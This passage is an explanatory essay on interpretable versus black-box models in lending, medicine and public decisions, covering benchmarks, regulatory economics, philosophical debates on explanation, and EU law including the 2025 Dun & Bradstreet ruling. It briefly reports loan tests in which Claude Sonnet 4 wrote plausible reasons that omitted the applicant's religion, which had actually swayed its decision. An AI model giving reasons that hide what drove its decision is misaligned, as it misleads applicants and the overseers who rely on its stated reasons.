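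The main interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). It adds up points as a points table does, but it learns a curve for each feature and adds further points for some pairs of features. It scored 0.8430, while the best black box scored 0.8440 and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 0.8405. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two features that people often acquire only after a diagnosis, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

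The EBM also helped the researchers investigate an unfair result. With a single cutoff, the model detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. The researchers could see that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Removing every term that involved sex reduced the gap to about 4 percentage points, and also adjusting each sex's starting score reduced it to about 1. Separate cutoffs for men and women worked equally well, even for a black box, so the EBM helped explain the gap but was not needed to fix it.

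On tabular data in general, however, complex models have recently pulled ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an autumn 2026 leaderboard that rates 99 methods across 51 datasets using Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a 400-point lead means that the higher-rated method should win about 91% of comparisons.

| Method | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM | Average error reduction available from the best method |
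|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained on many tables | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM, a combination of many decision trees | 1,410 | 71% | 17% |
| TabICL, an older pretrained model | 1,303 | 57% | 19% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

The last column is useful because one method can outperform another often but only by tiny margins. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.80, cutting the 0.20 gap to a perfect score by 21% would raise it to about 0.84, which could matter a great deal to a hospital.

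The top-rated method's lead over LightGBM grew from 37 points in *TabArena* (2025), the benchmark's original paper, to 547 in autumn 2026. The heart study did not test the models that now lead. Its best black box was TabICL, which is only slightly ahead of the EBM on this leaderboard too. The current leaders might not have helped much, since ten very different models got almost the same score, which suggests that little more can be learned from the survey answers. A bank would have to run the comparison on its own records.

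These results qualify the finding in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. Interpretable models also vary a good deal in performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for classification tasks, such as predicting whether someone will default. A developer who gives up after trying one simple model may therefore have missed a better one.

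Some models that researchers call interpretable are hard to interpret in practice. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) points out that explainable boosting machines and similar models can learn such irregular patterns for pairs of features that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative forces each pattern into a simple shape, and it was nearly as accurate as the more irregular models on six datasets.

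### Why language models have no simple substitute

Nobody has built an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does. Text does not meet Rudin's condition about meaningful features. "Three missed payments" means the same thing in every row of a table, but "I have missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment" have opposite meanings despite sharing most of their words, so a table that assigned points to each word would give them similar scores. A language model also needs an enormous amount of stored knowledge to write whole documents on almost any subject, and nobody knows how to train a model that stores and uses that much knowledge in a form people can read.

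Rudin cites encouraging work in image recognition, where researchers have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But they still use an ordinary neural network to measure how alike the parts are, so a person can see which parts were compared without knowing why they were scored as similar.

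A law that allowed only interpretable models would rule out language models for the decisions it covered. A lender might lose little, because it could use a language model to copy income and debts from an applicant's letters onto a form, let the applicant correct the form, and then make the decision with a points table. A hospital that wants summaries of long medical notes has no such alternative and would have to go back to having staff write the summaries.

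### A regulator, a lender and three rules

If a complex model predicts better, a regulator could allow it and check it through a limited explanation. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out mathematically when this is better than requiring a simple model.

In their model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator has slightly different goals, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession. The lender's preferred model is too complex to describe fully, so the regulator sees only a summary. To make it, the regulator picks a few variables and finds the weights that best reproduce the lender's scores from those variables alone. It can then require particular weights, and the lender adjusts its model to match them but otherwise keeps the predictions it prefers.

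Call the lender's preferred score L and the regulator's R. The regulator's loss under each rule is the average, across applicants, of:

- no oversight: (L − R)²
- simple models only: (R − s)², where s is the simple model closest to R
- a complex model with a limited explanation: (L − R − e)², where e is the part of the disagreement that the explanation's variables can capture

Suppose the regulator loses 10 units from the disagreement between the two, and 9 units with even the best simple model because it predicts poorly. If the explanation captures most of the disagreement and leaves a loss of only 2 units, the third rule is clearly best. If it leaves a loss of 9.5, the regulator should insist on a simple model. If the disagreement caused a loss of only 1 unit to begin with, even no oversight is much better than a simple model.

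In this model, a well-chosen explanation is always at least as good as no oversight, because checking is free. If checking costs money, it makes sense to leave the lender alone when the regulator and the lender want nearly the same thing. Their aims can coincide even if they care about different people. For example, a hospital may care only about its own patients while its software supplier cares about patients everywhere, but a flexible model that predicts each patient's risk correctly satisfies both.

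The choice of variables for the explanation matters because the lender can use the others as it likes. Suppose a credit line secured on a home is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. A regulator who fears a recession should ask how the model treats the credit line. It would gain little from an explanation of how the model treats past defaults, even if those explain most of the score. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best explanation uses the variables that best predict the disagreement between lender and regulator. For a regulator worried about racial gaps, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race, which may predict repayment poorly.

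### What the credit data show

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables, while the simple model and the explanations used five. The approval gap is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants when the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%.

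| Rule | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no oversight | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | about 0 | 0.1031 |

Both kinds of explanation led to smaller gaps and better predictions than either simple model. The general explanation used the variables that best predicted repayment, such as how often people had paid late. The targeted one included average card limits and whether people paid off their balances. In a second test, where the regulator feared a recession, targeting made little difference because mostly the same variables predicted defaults in good and bad economic times.

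Some of the harm from using the simple model fell on borrowers. In the second test, under good economic conditions, the simple model, which used five variables, approved 63% of people who would default, compared with 53% for the complex model. It also approved slightly fewer of the people who would repay. If 15% of 10,000 applicants would default, a lender using the simple model would make about 147 more bad loans and refuse about 123 more people who would have repaid.

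But five variables is a very strict limit. Blattner and colleagues report that an ordinary linear model with all 518 variables had a prediction error of 0.0959, close to the complex model's 0.0934. So about 85% of the accuracy lost with the five-variable model came from dropping variables, and about 15% from giving up the complex method. They found similar results with ten and twenty variables. They did not test whether an EBM or a longer points table, adjusted to reduce the racial gap, would do as well as their regulated black box. Their results are therefore strong evidence against very short models, but much weaker evidence against interpretable models in general.

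### A regulator who knows less and a lender who hides more

The regulator in this model has almost enough data and skill to do the lending itself. To set the right weights, it needs to know how repayment depends on every variable, and in the credit test it effectively trains its own complex model on the lender's data.

The regulator also has to know what kind of misconduct it suspects. An explanation designed to detect racial gaps may not reveal that a model treats disabled applicants badly. A regulator with no particular suspicion would have to use the general explanation, which still reduced the racial gap from 4.5 points to 0.9, but that result may not hold for other harms.

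The lender here cares only about accuracy and doesn't try to get around the explanation. A less honest lender could easily do so. Suppose the regulator requires a foreign address to have no effect on scores on average. The lender could subtract 20 points from foreign applicants who rent and add 20 to those who own homes. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero and the regulator sees nothing wrong. Bordt and colleagues worried about the same freedom when a lender chooses its own explanations, although here the regulator can at least change the variables without warning.

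Some harms do not appear in the data. Blattner and colleagues had to infer race from names and addresses. They had no repayment records for people whom lenders had refused, so for the recession test they assumed that all of these people would default in a recession and none in good times. Credit files also don't record who decided not to apply because they expected a refusal. Fining lenders for bad results would avoid the need for an explanation, but Blattner and colleagues note that this is slow and that a regulator may not be able to tell a bad choice from bad luck.

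### How much explainability a firm chooses

A firm can also decide how difficult its model is to examine. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, study this choice with a model in which a firm minimises

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

Here x is how explainable the firm's system is, and p is the chance that it obeys the law. C is the cost of making the system more or less explainable than it naturally is, and Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because staff can find problems more easily. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit detects the misconduct (η), and the fine (F).

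Explainability therefore helps both the firm's staff and the regulator's auditors. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 10%, the chance of an audit is 50% and the fine is £10 million. If a clearer system raises the audit's chance of success from 20% to 60%, the expected fine rises from £100,000 to £300,000. The firm gains from the clearer system only if the system saves it more than £200,000 elsewhere. Otherwise the firm has a reason to keep the system obscure, or even to make it more obscure.

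With no regulation, the firm leaves explainability at its natural level. Audits lead the firm to increase explainability if it mainly helps the firm's own staff, and to reduce it if it mainly helps the auditors. If auditors can detect nothing in the existing system, the regulator does not audit and the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

The regulator could also require firms to disclose how explainable their systems are before it decides whom to audit. It may then leave firms with explainable systems alone because they are more likely to comply, which rewards openness. Or it may audit them more because it is more likely to catch any violations, which Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism. Disclosure can backfire in this way when fines are small and explainability helps auditors much more than it helps the firm.

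When audits lead firms to make their systems harder to understand, Lambin and Raizonville suggest either setting a minimum standard of explainability or dropping audits altogether. Dropping audits looks weak even in their own model, because a firm that faces no fine makes no effort to comply. The system would be easier to understand, but nobody would use that to prevent misconduct. A minimum standard avoids this problem, though they concede that someone would have to define and measure explainability.

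The model isn't based on data, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms actually use complexity to avoid scrutiny. But it suggests that regulators should prefer audits that work equally well on opaque systems, such as changing an applicant's religion and rerunning the application. A firm gains little by using an opaque system to evade such a test, and in the model these audits always encourage it to invest in explainability.

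Lambin and Raizonville assume the regulator must prove misconduct, and expect firms would have much stronger reasons to make their AI explainable if they had to prove their innocence. Rudin's two policy proposals also put more of the burden on firms. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

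The ban is harder to enforce, because a firm that has not found a good interpretable model may not have looked hard. The reporting rule at least makes the firm look, and gives the regulator a number to question. Under either rule, the regulator has to decide how small a difference in performance counts as equal. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set their margin in advance, at 0.005 AUROC. On the credit data of Blattner and colleagues, the complex model scored 0.8672 and a logistic regression with all the variables scored 0.8626, which is just within that margin. But that regression is a sum of 518 terms, so the regulator would also have to decide whether a person can follow it.

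## Do we ask more explanation of machines than of people and medicines?

Nobody can trace how a loan officer's brain reaches a decision either. After a short interview, an officer might have refused our applicant mainly because of a creased shirt, yet sincerely written "unreliable payer" on the file. Doctors also prescribe some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work. If society accepts these gaps in explanation, a bank can fairly ask why its classifier should have to be easier to explain.

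### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, disagrees with them but sets out their argument clearly:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
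2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

One of their targets was a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks.

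Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think a machine's explanation should resemble the kind people give each other. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends don't need an account of her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the design stance, which explains how the parts of a thing work together. For a car insurance model, Zerilli and colleagues would accept a list of factors and their influence on the price, or a statement that driving less at night would have lowered it.

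### What people's reasons are worth

A good deal of evidence supports the first premise. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review that found hostile publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, although nearly all of them try to be impartial. People also give recent events more weight than older ones, and can handle only three or four relationships between facts at a time. A judge can write that the defendant's age counted for little and the victim's injuries for a lot, but nobody, including the judge, can observe how the judge's brain arrived at those weights.

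People also accept explanations that tell them little. In a 1978 experiment, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone in if that person added "because I have to make copies" than if they gave no reason, though everyone in the queue had to make copies. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports one team's view that people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

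This evidence shows that stated reasons are often incomplete and sometimes false, but it does not give rates for either. Letting someone jump a photocopier queue is also a much less serious decision than imposing a prison sentence. The empty reason no longer helped when the person asking had many pages to copy.

But a judge's written reasons do more than describe the judge's mind. If a judgment states that a first offence deserves leniency, the next first offender can hold the court to that. An appeal court can reject an unlawful reason even if the judge started from a hunch. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that institutions explain themselves by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. None of this requires access to anyone's private motives,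 and Lazar thinks institutions using AI could meet the same demands with existing techniques.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote before language models could produce a page of humanlike reasons on request. That ability makes their standard much easier to meet, at least in appearance. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave such reasons but left out the applicant's religion, which had changed its decision. Nobody is committed to those reasons unless the bank adopts them as its own.

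An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog favours keeping the existing human standard for public decisions. Under that standard, the agency remains fully responsible for a decision, however it was reached, and must answer questions about it in ordinary language. This works only if an official checks the reasons against the case. An official who just writes a justification for a score is inventing reasons afterwards, which is the habit that Zerilli and colleagues describe.

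### Grounds for asking more of machines

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a higher standard of explanation for machines. It starts with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor sent a wrong reading, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, which explains behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, the software "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That account is of little use to an engineer, who needs to know that a single faulty sensor could cause a disaster.

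Some human behaviour also calls for a design explanation, such as involuntary swearing caused by a neurological disorder. But nobody can trace most human decisions through the brain, or rewire the brain afterwards, whereas engineers can inspect and change software. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for how machines decide than for how other people do, and should by default make machines as transparent as they can at a reasonable cost. They also mention, without pursuing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

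The Boeing software followed rules that engineers had written, so the crash shows why investigators need design details but tells us little about neural networks. Günther and Kasirzadeh have a separate argument for those. Suppose a network that looks for dogs in pictures relies on the quantity

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this, so the network has no reasons of the human kind to report, and nobody can verify that a simplified explanation is faithful. Interpretability research has since weakened this argument a little, but descriptions of neurons still rarely add up to a reason for a decision.

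Hill challenges only the second premise. Hill argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, because human brains evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so their hidden processes may go wrong in unfamiliar ways. Hill would also distrust humans who varied that much, and so denies that treating AI differently is a double standard.

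Hill gives no measurements, and human prejudice also harms people. But the loan tests contain a small example of an unfamiliar error. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion more often, so an examiner who looked only for prejudice against religious minorities would have missed it.

Machines also repeat their mistakes. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they all rent the same model and give it the same data, all five will refuse one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, an applicant wrongly refused by one bank can't get a loan from the other four.

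Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions affect just as many people, such as a supreme court's rulings, which bind a whole country. They argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever is deciding. This principle is sensible, but it implies that some machines should be explained more fully than the people they replace. Supreme courts publish long, reasoned judgments, while a loan officer may write a line or two. If one model replaces 500 loan officers, far more depends on it than on any one of them, so the bank that runs it would have to explain more.

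People may also have nobody to question. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator pointed out that they used to phone their caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, and now had no one to call. The state could have kept the caseworkers whatever software it bought, so the complaint is about how the state used the software. In one respect a model is easier to test than a person, because a tester can submit the same application a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas a judge would notice the repetition.

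### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors can rely on trials when they lack an explanation. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in age, diet and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the treated group does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment probably made the difference.

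Convincing explanations have misled doctors, sometimes badly. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until a series of trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements developed cancer and died more often than those who were not. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most had a theory behind them.

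On this view, hospitals should judge a diagnostic model by its results. If an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 tumours and an interpretable one finds 90, with equally few false alarms, choosing the interpretable one means missing five more tumours so that doctors can follow the model. Defenders of this view still want trials that compare each model with current practice, approval only for the task it was tested on, and further checks as conditions change.

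### How far a model resembles a drug

Aspirin sold next year will contain the same molecule as this year's, but the supplier of a model can replace it overnight, and the new version may fail on cases that the old one got right. A hospital can insist on keeping the tested version, but its mix of patients can still change. This is a problem for drugs too, since patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trial, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. But human bodies change slowly, whereas a recession can alter within months who repays a loan. People can also adapt to a model once they know what improves their result, for example by applying for loans in the morning.

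Many models have never gone through anything like a drug trial. Developers often test a model on old patient records, which shows how well it predicts those patients' outcomes. To learn whether the model helps patients, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to use it and others not to, then compare how their patients did.

In a well-known case, a neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in great danger.

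A trial might have revealed this, but only after some patients had come to harm. Doctors who could see how the model treated asthma could object before anyone used it. Defenders of black boxes reply, correctly, that the hospital should test a model for the exact decision it will support. But somebody first has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs care.

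Lazar argues that the medical example depends on three conditions that are often missing elsewhere. Researchers can verify treatments in trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. A parole board, by contrast, never learns whether the prisoners it kept inside would have reoffended. A benefits agency under orders to cut spending does not share the claimant's goal. Unlike patients, who can usually decline a pill, prisoners cannot refuse to be scored.

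### Useful explanations and owed explanations

Many reasons for wanting an explanation are instrumental, meaning that it matters because of what people can do with it. Our applicant might discover that the debt collection account belongs to somebody else, or learn what to change before applying again. The bank's engineers might find a fault and fix it. These reasons lose their force if something else serves the same purpose better. If a regulator catches more discrimination by changing the religion in applicants' data and rerunning the model, it should prefer that to reading explanations.

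Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) use this point in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

Even when people need an explanation, they may not need much detail. Australia's Robodebt system, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, made nearly the same mistake as Michigan's MiDAS when it spread recipients' income evenly over the year. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case.

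Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account. People need this ability wherever an institution has power over them and they can't realistically avoid it. The right covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and one of the main examples is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without being told the charge. The right entitles people to a general description of the rules, the reasons for them and what tends to bring about the result they want, along with free expert help in using this information.

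Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer a possible objection that evidence of unfair treatment is enough without an explanation. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not know what a red score meant.

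Lazar argues that people who govern others need authorisation and must follow proper procedures, and that the governed must be able to tell whether they meet both requirements. This argument depends less on what any individual does with the explanation. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record of who they are. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any.

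On this account, decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, which can receive them through its representatives if publication would be dangerous. Lazar adds in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that cost-benefit analysis is not enough to justify governing power. By contrast, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023) that decision-makers owe a certain kind of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty.

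### An oracle on the parole board

To separate these reasons, imagine an oracle that always knows whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime within five years of release. It answers yes or no and never explains. A parole board releases everyone who gets a no, and one prisoner gets a yes.

The prediction contains no mistake, so the prisoner lacks the usual grounds for an appeal, but he still does not know what to change. If the answer depends on his drinking, treatment might change next year's answer from yes to no, which would help both him and the public. This reason for an explanation is instrumental, but it applies even when the prediction is perfectly accurate.

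A prediction can also be correct because of an injustice. The prisoner might commit the crime only because a gang would force him to and the police would not protect him. The board would be keeping him in prison because of somebody else's failure, and nobody could tell this from a record of accurate predictions.

Somebody also had to decide that the board should ask about violent crime rather than all crime, and about five years rather than two. The board can explain and defend those choices without knowing how the oracle works, and a legislature can change them. That would meet much of what Vredenburgh and Lazar ask for. Lazar would still object. In his example, a person who makes every decision by horoscope is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them, even if everything turns out well.

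The alternative to the oracle might be a human board that writes careful reasons. If 700 of 1,000 prisoners would commit no violent crime, and the board wrongly keeps 20% of those 700 in prison, few of the 140 people affected would think the reasons made up for it. Lazar holds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, but allows that an extremely valuable goal can justify power that lacks proper legitimacy. Sparing 140 people from needless imprisonment might be such a goal.

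But no real board could be sure it had such an oracle. To check the yes answers, it would have to release prisoners it expected to attack someone.

### Where demonstrated reliability is enough

Reliability can be enough without an explanation when someone can check the results fairly soon, including for people the system turned down, and when the model and the people it is used on remain similar to those in the tests. It also helps if the affected person shares the deployer's aim or can say no. A model that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist can meet these conditions. So can a fraud filter that holds a card payment until the customer confirms it by phone, because most false alarms are discovered within minutes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review from 2025, finds a compelling case against autonomous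 black boxes but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

Decisions about parole, benefit sanctions and dismissals from public jobs do not meet the conditions. The agency holds authority over people who cannot opt out, and it often never learns how a refused case would have turned out. At a minimum, it should state the rule, the reasons for the rule and the evidence it used, and let the person respond. If an agency cannot do this when it uses a model, it should not use the model for these decisions, however well the model scores. Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, if an opaque procedure gives people no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

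Loans fall in between. A bank does not govern our applicant, and on Lazar's account it acts with society's permission rather than on society's behalf, so it owes less explanation than a court does. But our applicant may need credit to buy a home, and has little choice if every lender rents the same model. Vredenburgh suggests that personalised explanations matter less where lenders must use a variety of scoring models.

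Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Hill would disagree less with Zerilli and colleagues if someone measured whether AI systems fail less predictably than people do. Karlan and Kugelberg disagree with Vredenburgh partly about how often only an explanation will protect someone. Günther and Kasirzadeh want design details wherever the cost is reasonable, and how much those details add depends on how many faults they would help engineers find. Zerilli and colleagues would probably accept stricter rules for machines that became far more accurate and less biased than people, since regulators could then aim for the best the machines can do. But Lazar and those who care only about results could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether a community should let itself be governed by decisions it cannot understand.

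## What explanations does the law require, and can they be given?

People in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and since the 1970s US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Neither rule requires a company to trace a decision through its model's parameters. How much a company must explain depends largely on how courts interpret phrases such as "meaningful information".

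### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

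CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to this information, her credit was very good, although the firm's assessment had led to the refusal.

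Even if the statement about equal weighting was true, it explained very little. Suppose a score is the equally weighted average of three values, for age, sex and address, and a customer gets 80, 70 and 15, for a score of 55. The customer can't tell that their address pulled the score down, because they know only the weights.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell CK more. The firm went to court, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged the city in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her. The expert listed four items:

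- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points

To let CK check these, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

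The expert's list suits a system like our bank's points table. A neural network does not give each factor a fixed value, so a bank using one could not supply the list's third item in the same form.

### What the court decided

Legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three main positions from 2017. Goodman and Flaxman thought it did. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, partly because the only explicit mention of an explanation is in a recital, an introductory passage that is not legally binding. Selbst and Powles thought the GDPR's various rights, taken together, required explanations in practice.

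On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. But the court also held that a company cannot avoid this duty by citing the complexity of its system. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

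The court suggested that the firm could comply by telling CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, if the Vienna court found that sufficient. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for any model.

The words "actually applied" matter for language models because a model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed the decision. If a bank sends an applicant such reasoning, it has not described what it actually applied, however clear the letter is. The court did not say how CK could check whether an explanation was true, but it held that if the firm's real assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her, she was entitled to see the real one and have the difference explained.

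Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

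The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won her case in Austria, and it sent the dispute back to Vienna. The phone contract would have cost €120 a year. Few people would go to this much trouble over that sum, so the right will protect most people only if companies comply without a lawsuit or regulators make them.

### When a person signs the decision

The right to an explanation of the logic covers decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on the person. Article 22 bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

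The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way to avoid explaining a decision. A credit agency can say that it only calculates scores, and the bank can say that one of its staff made the decision. The applicant might then have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank might not know how the agency calculated the score.

The CJEU mostly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it had never refused her anything.

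The law is less clear when staff use a score as one consideration among several. If a bank's officers overturn the score in 30% of cases, the bank has a fair argument that they do not draw strongly on it, but the argument is weak if they overturn it in one case in 1,000. Applicants don't know these figures, but a regulator could ask for them.

### A separate rule for consumer loans

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive avoids much of this difficulty. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

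A borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The explanation is part of a right to human intervention, so the lender cannot fully comply by sending an automatic letter.

The directive also limits what lenders may consider. The assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). If an explanation reveals that a lender counted something else, such as who the applicant's friends are, the applicant has grounds to object without having to show that the model predicts badly.

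### Does Article 86 of the AI Act already apply?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes two explanation duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, developers must give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output. This helps a bank that buys a model, but gives the bank's applicants nothing directly.

According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for credit scoring and for sorting job applications. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or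 fundamental rights.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect.

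In practice, though, nobody can use Article 86 yet, because Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission told member states in a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The Commission was discussing an earlier proposal and its view does not bind the courts, but the final regulation postpones the same sections. It would probably not help an applicant to argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed.

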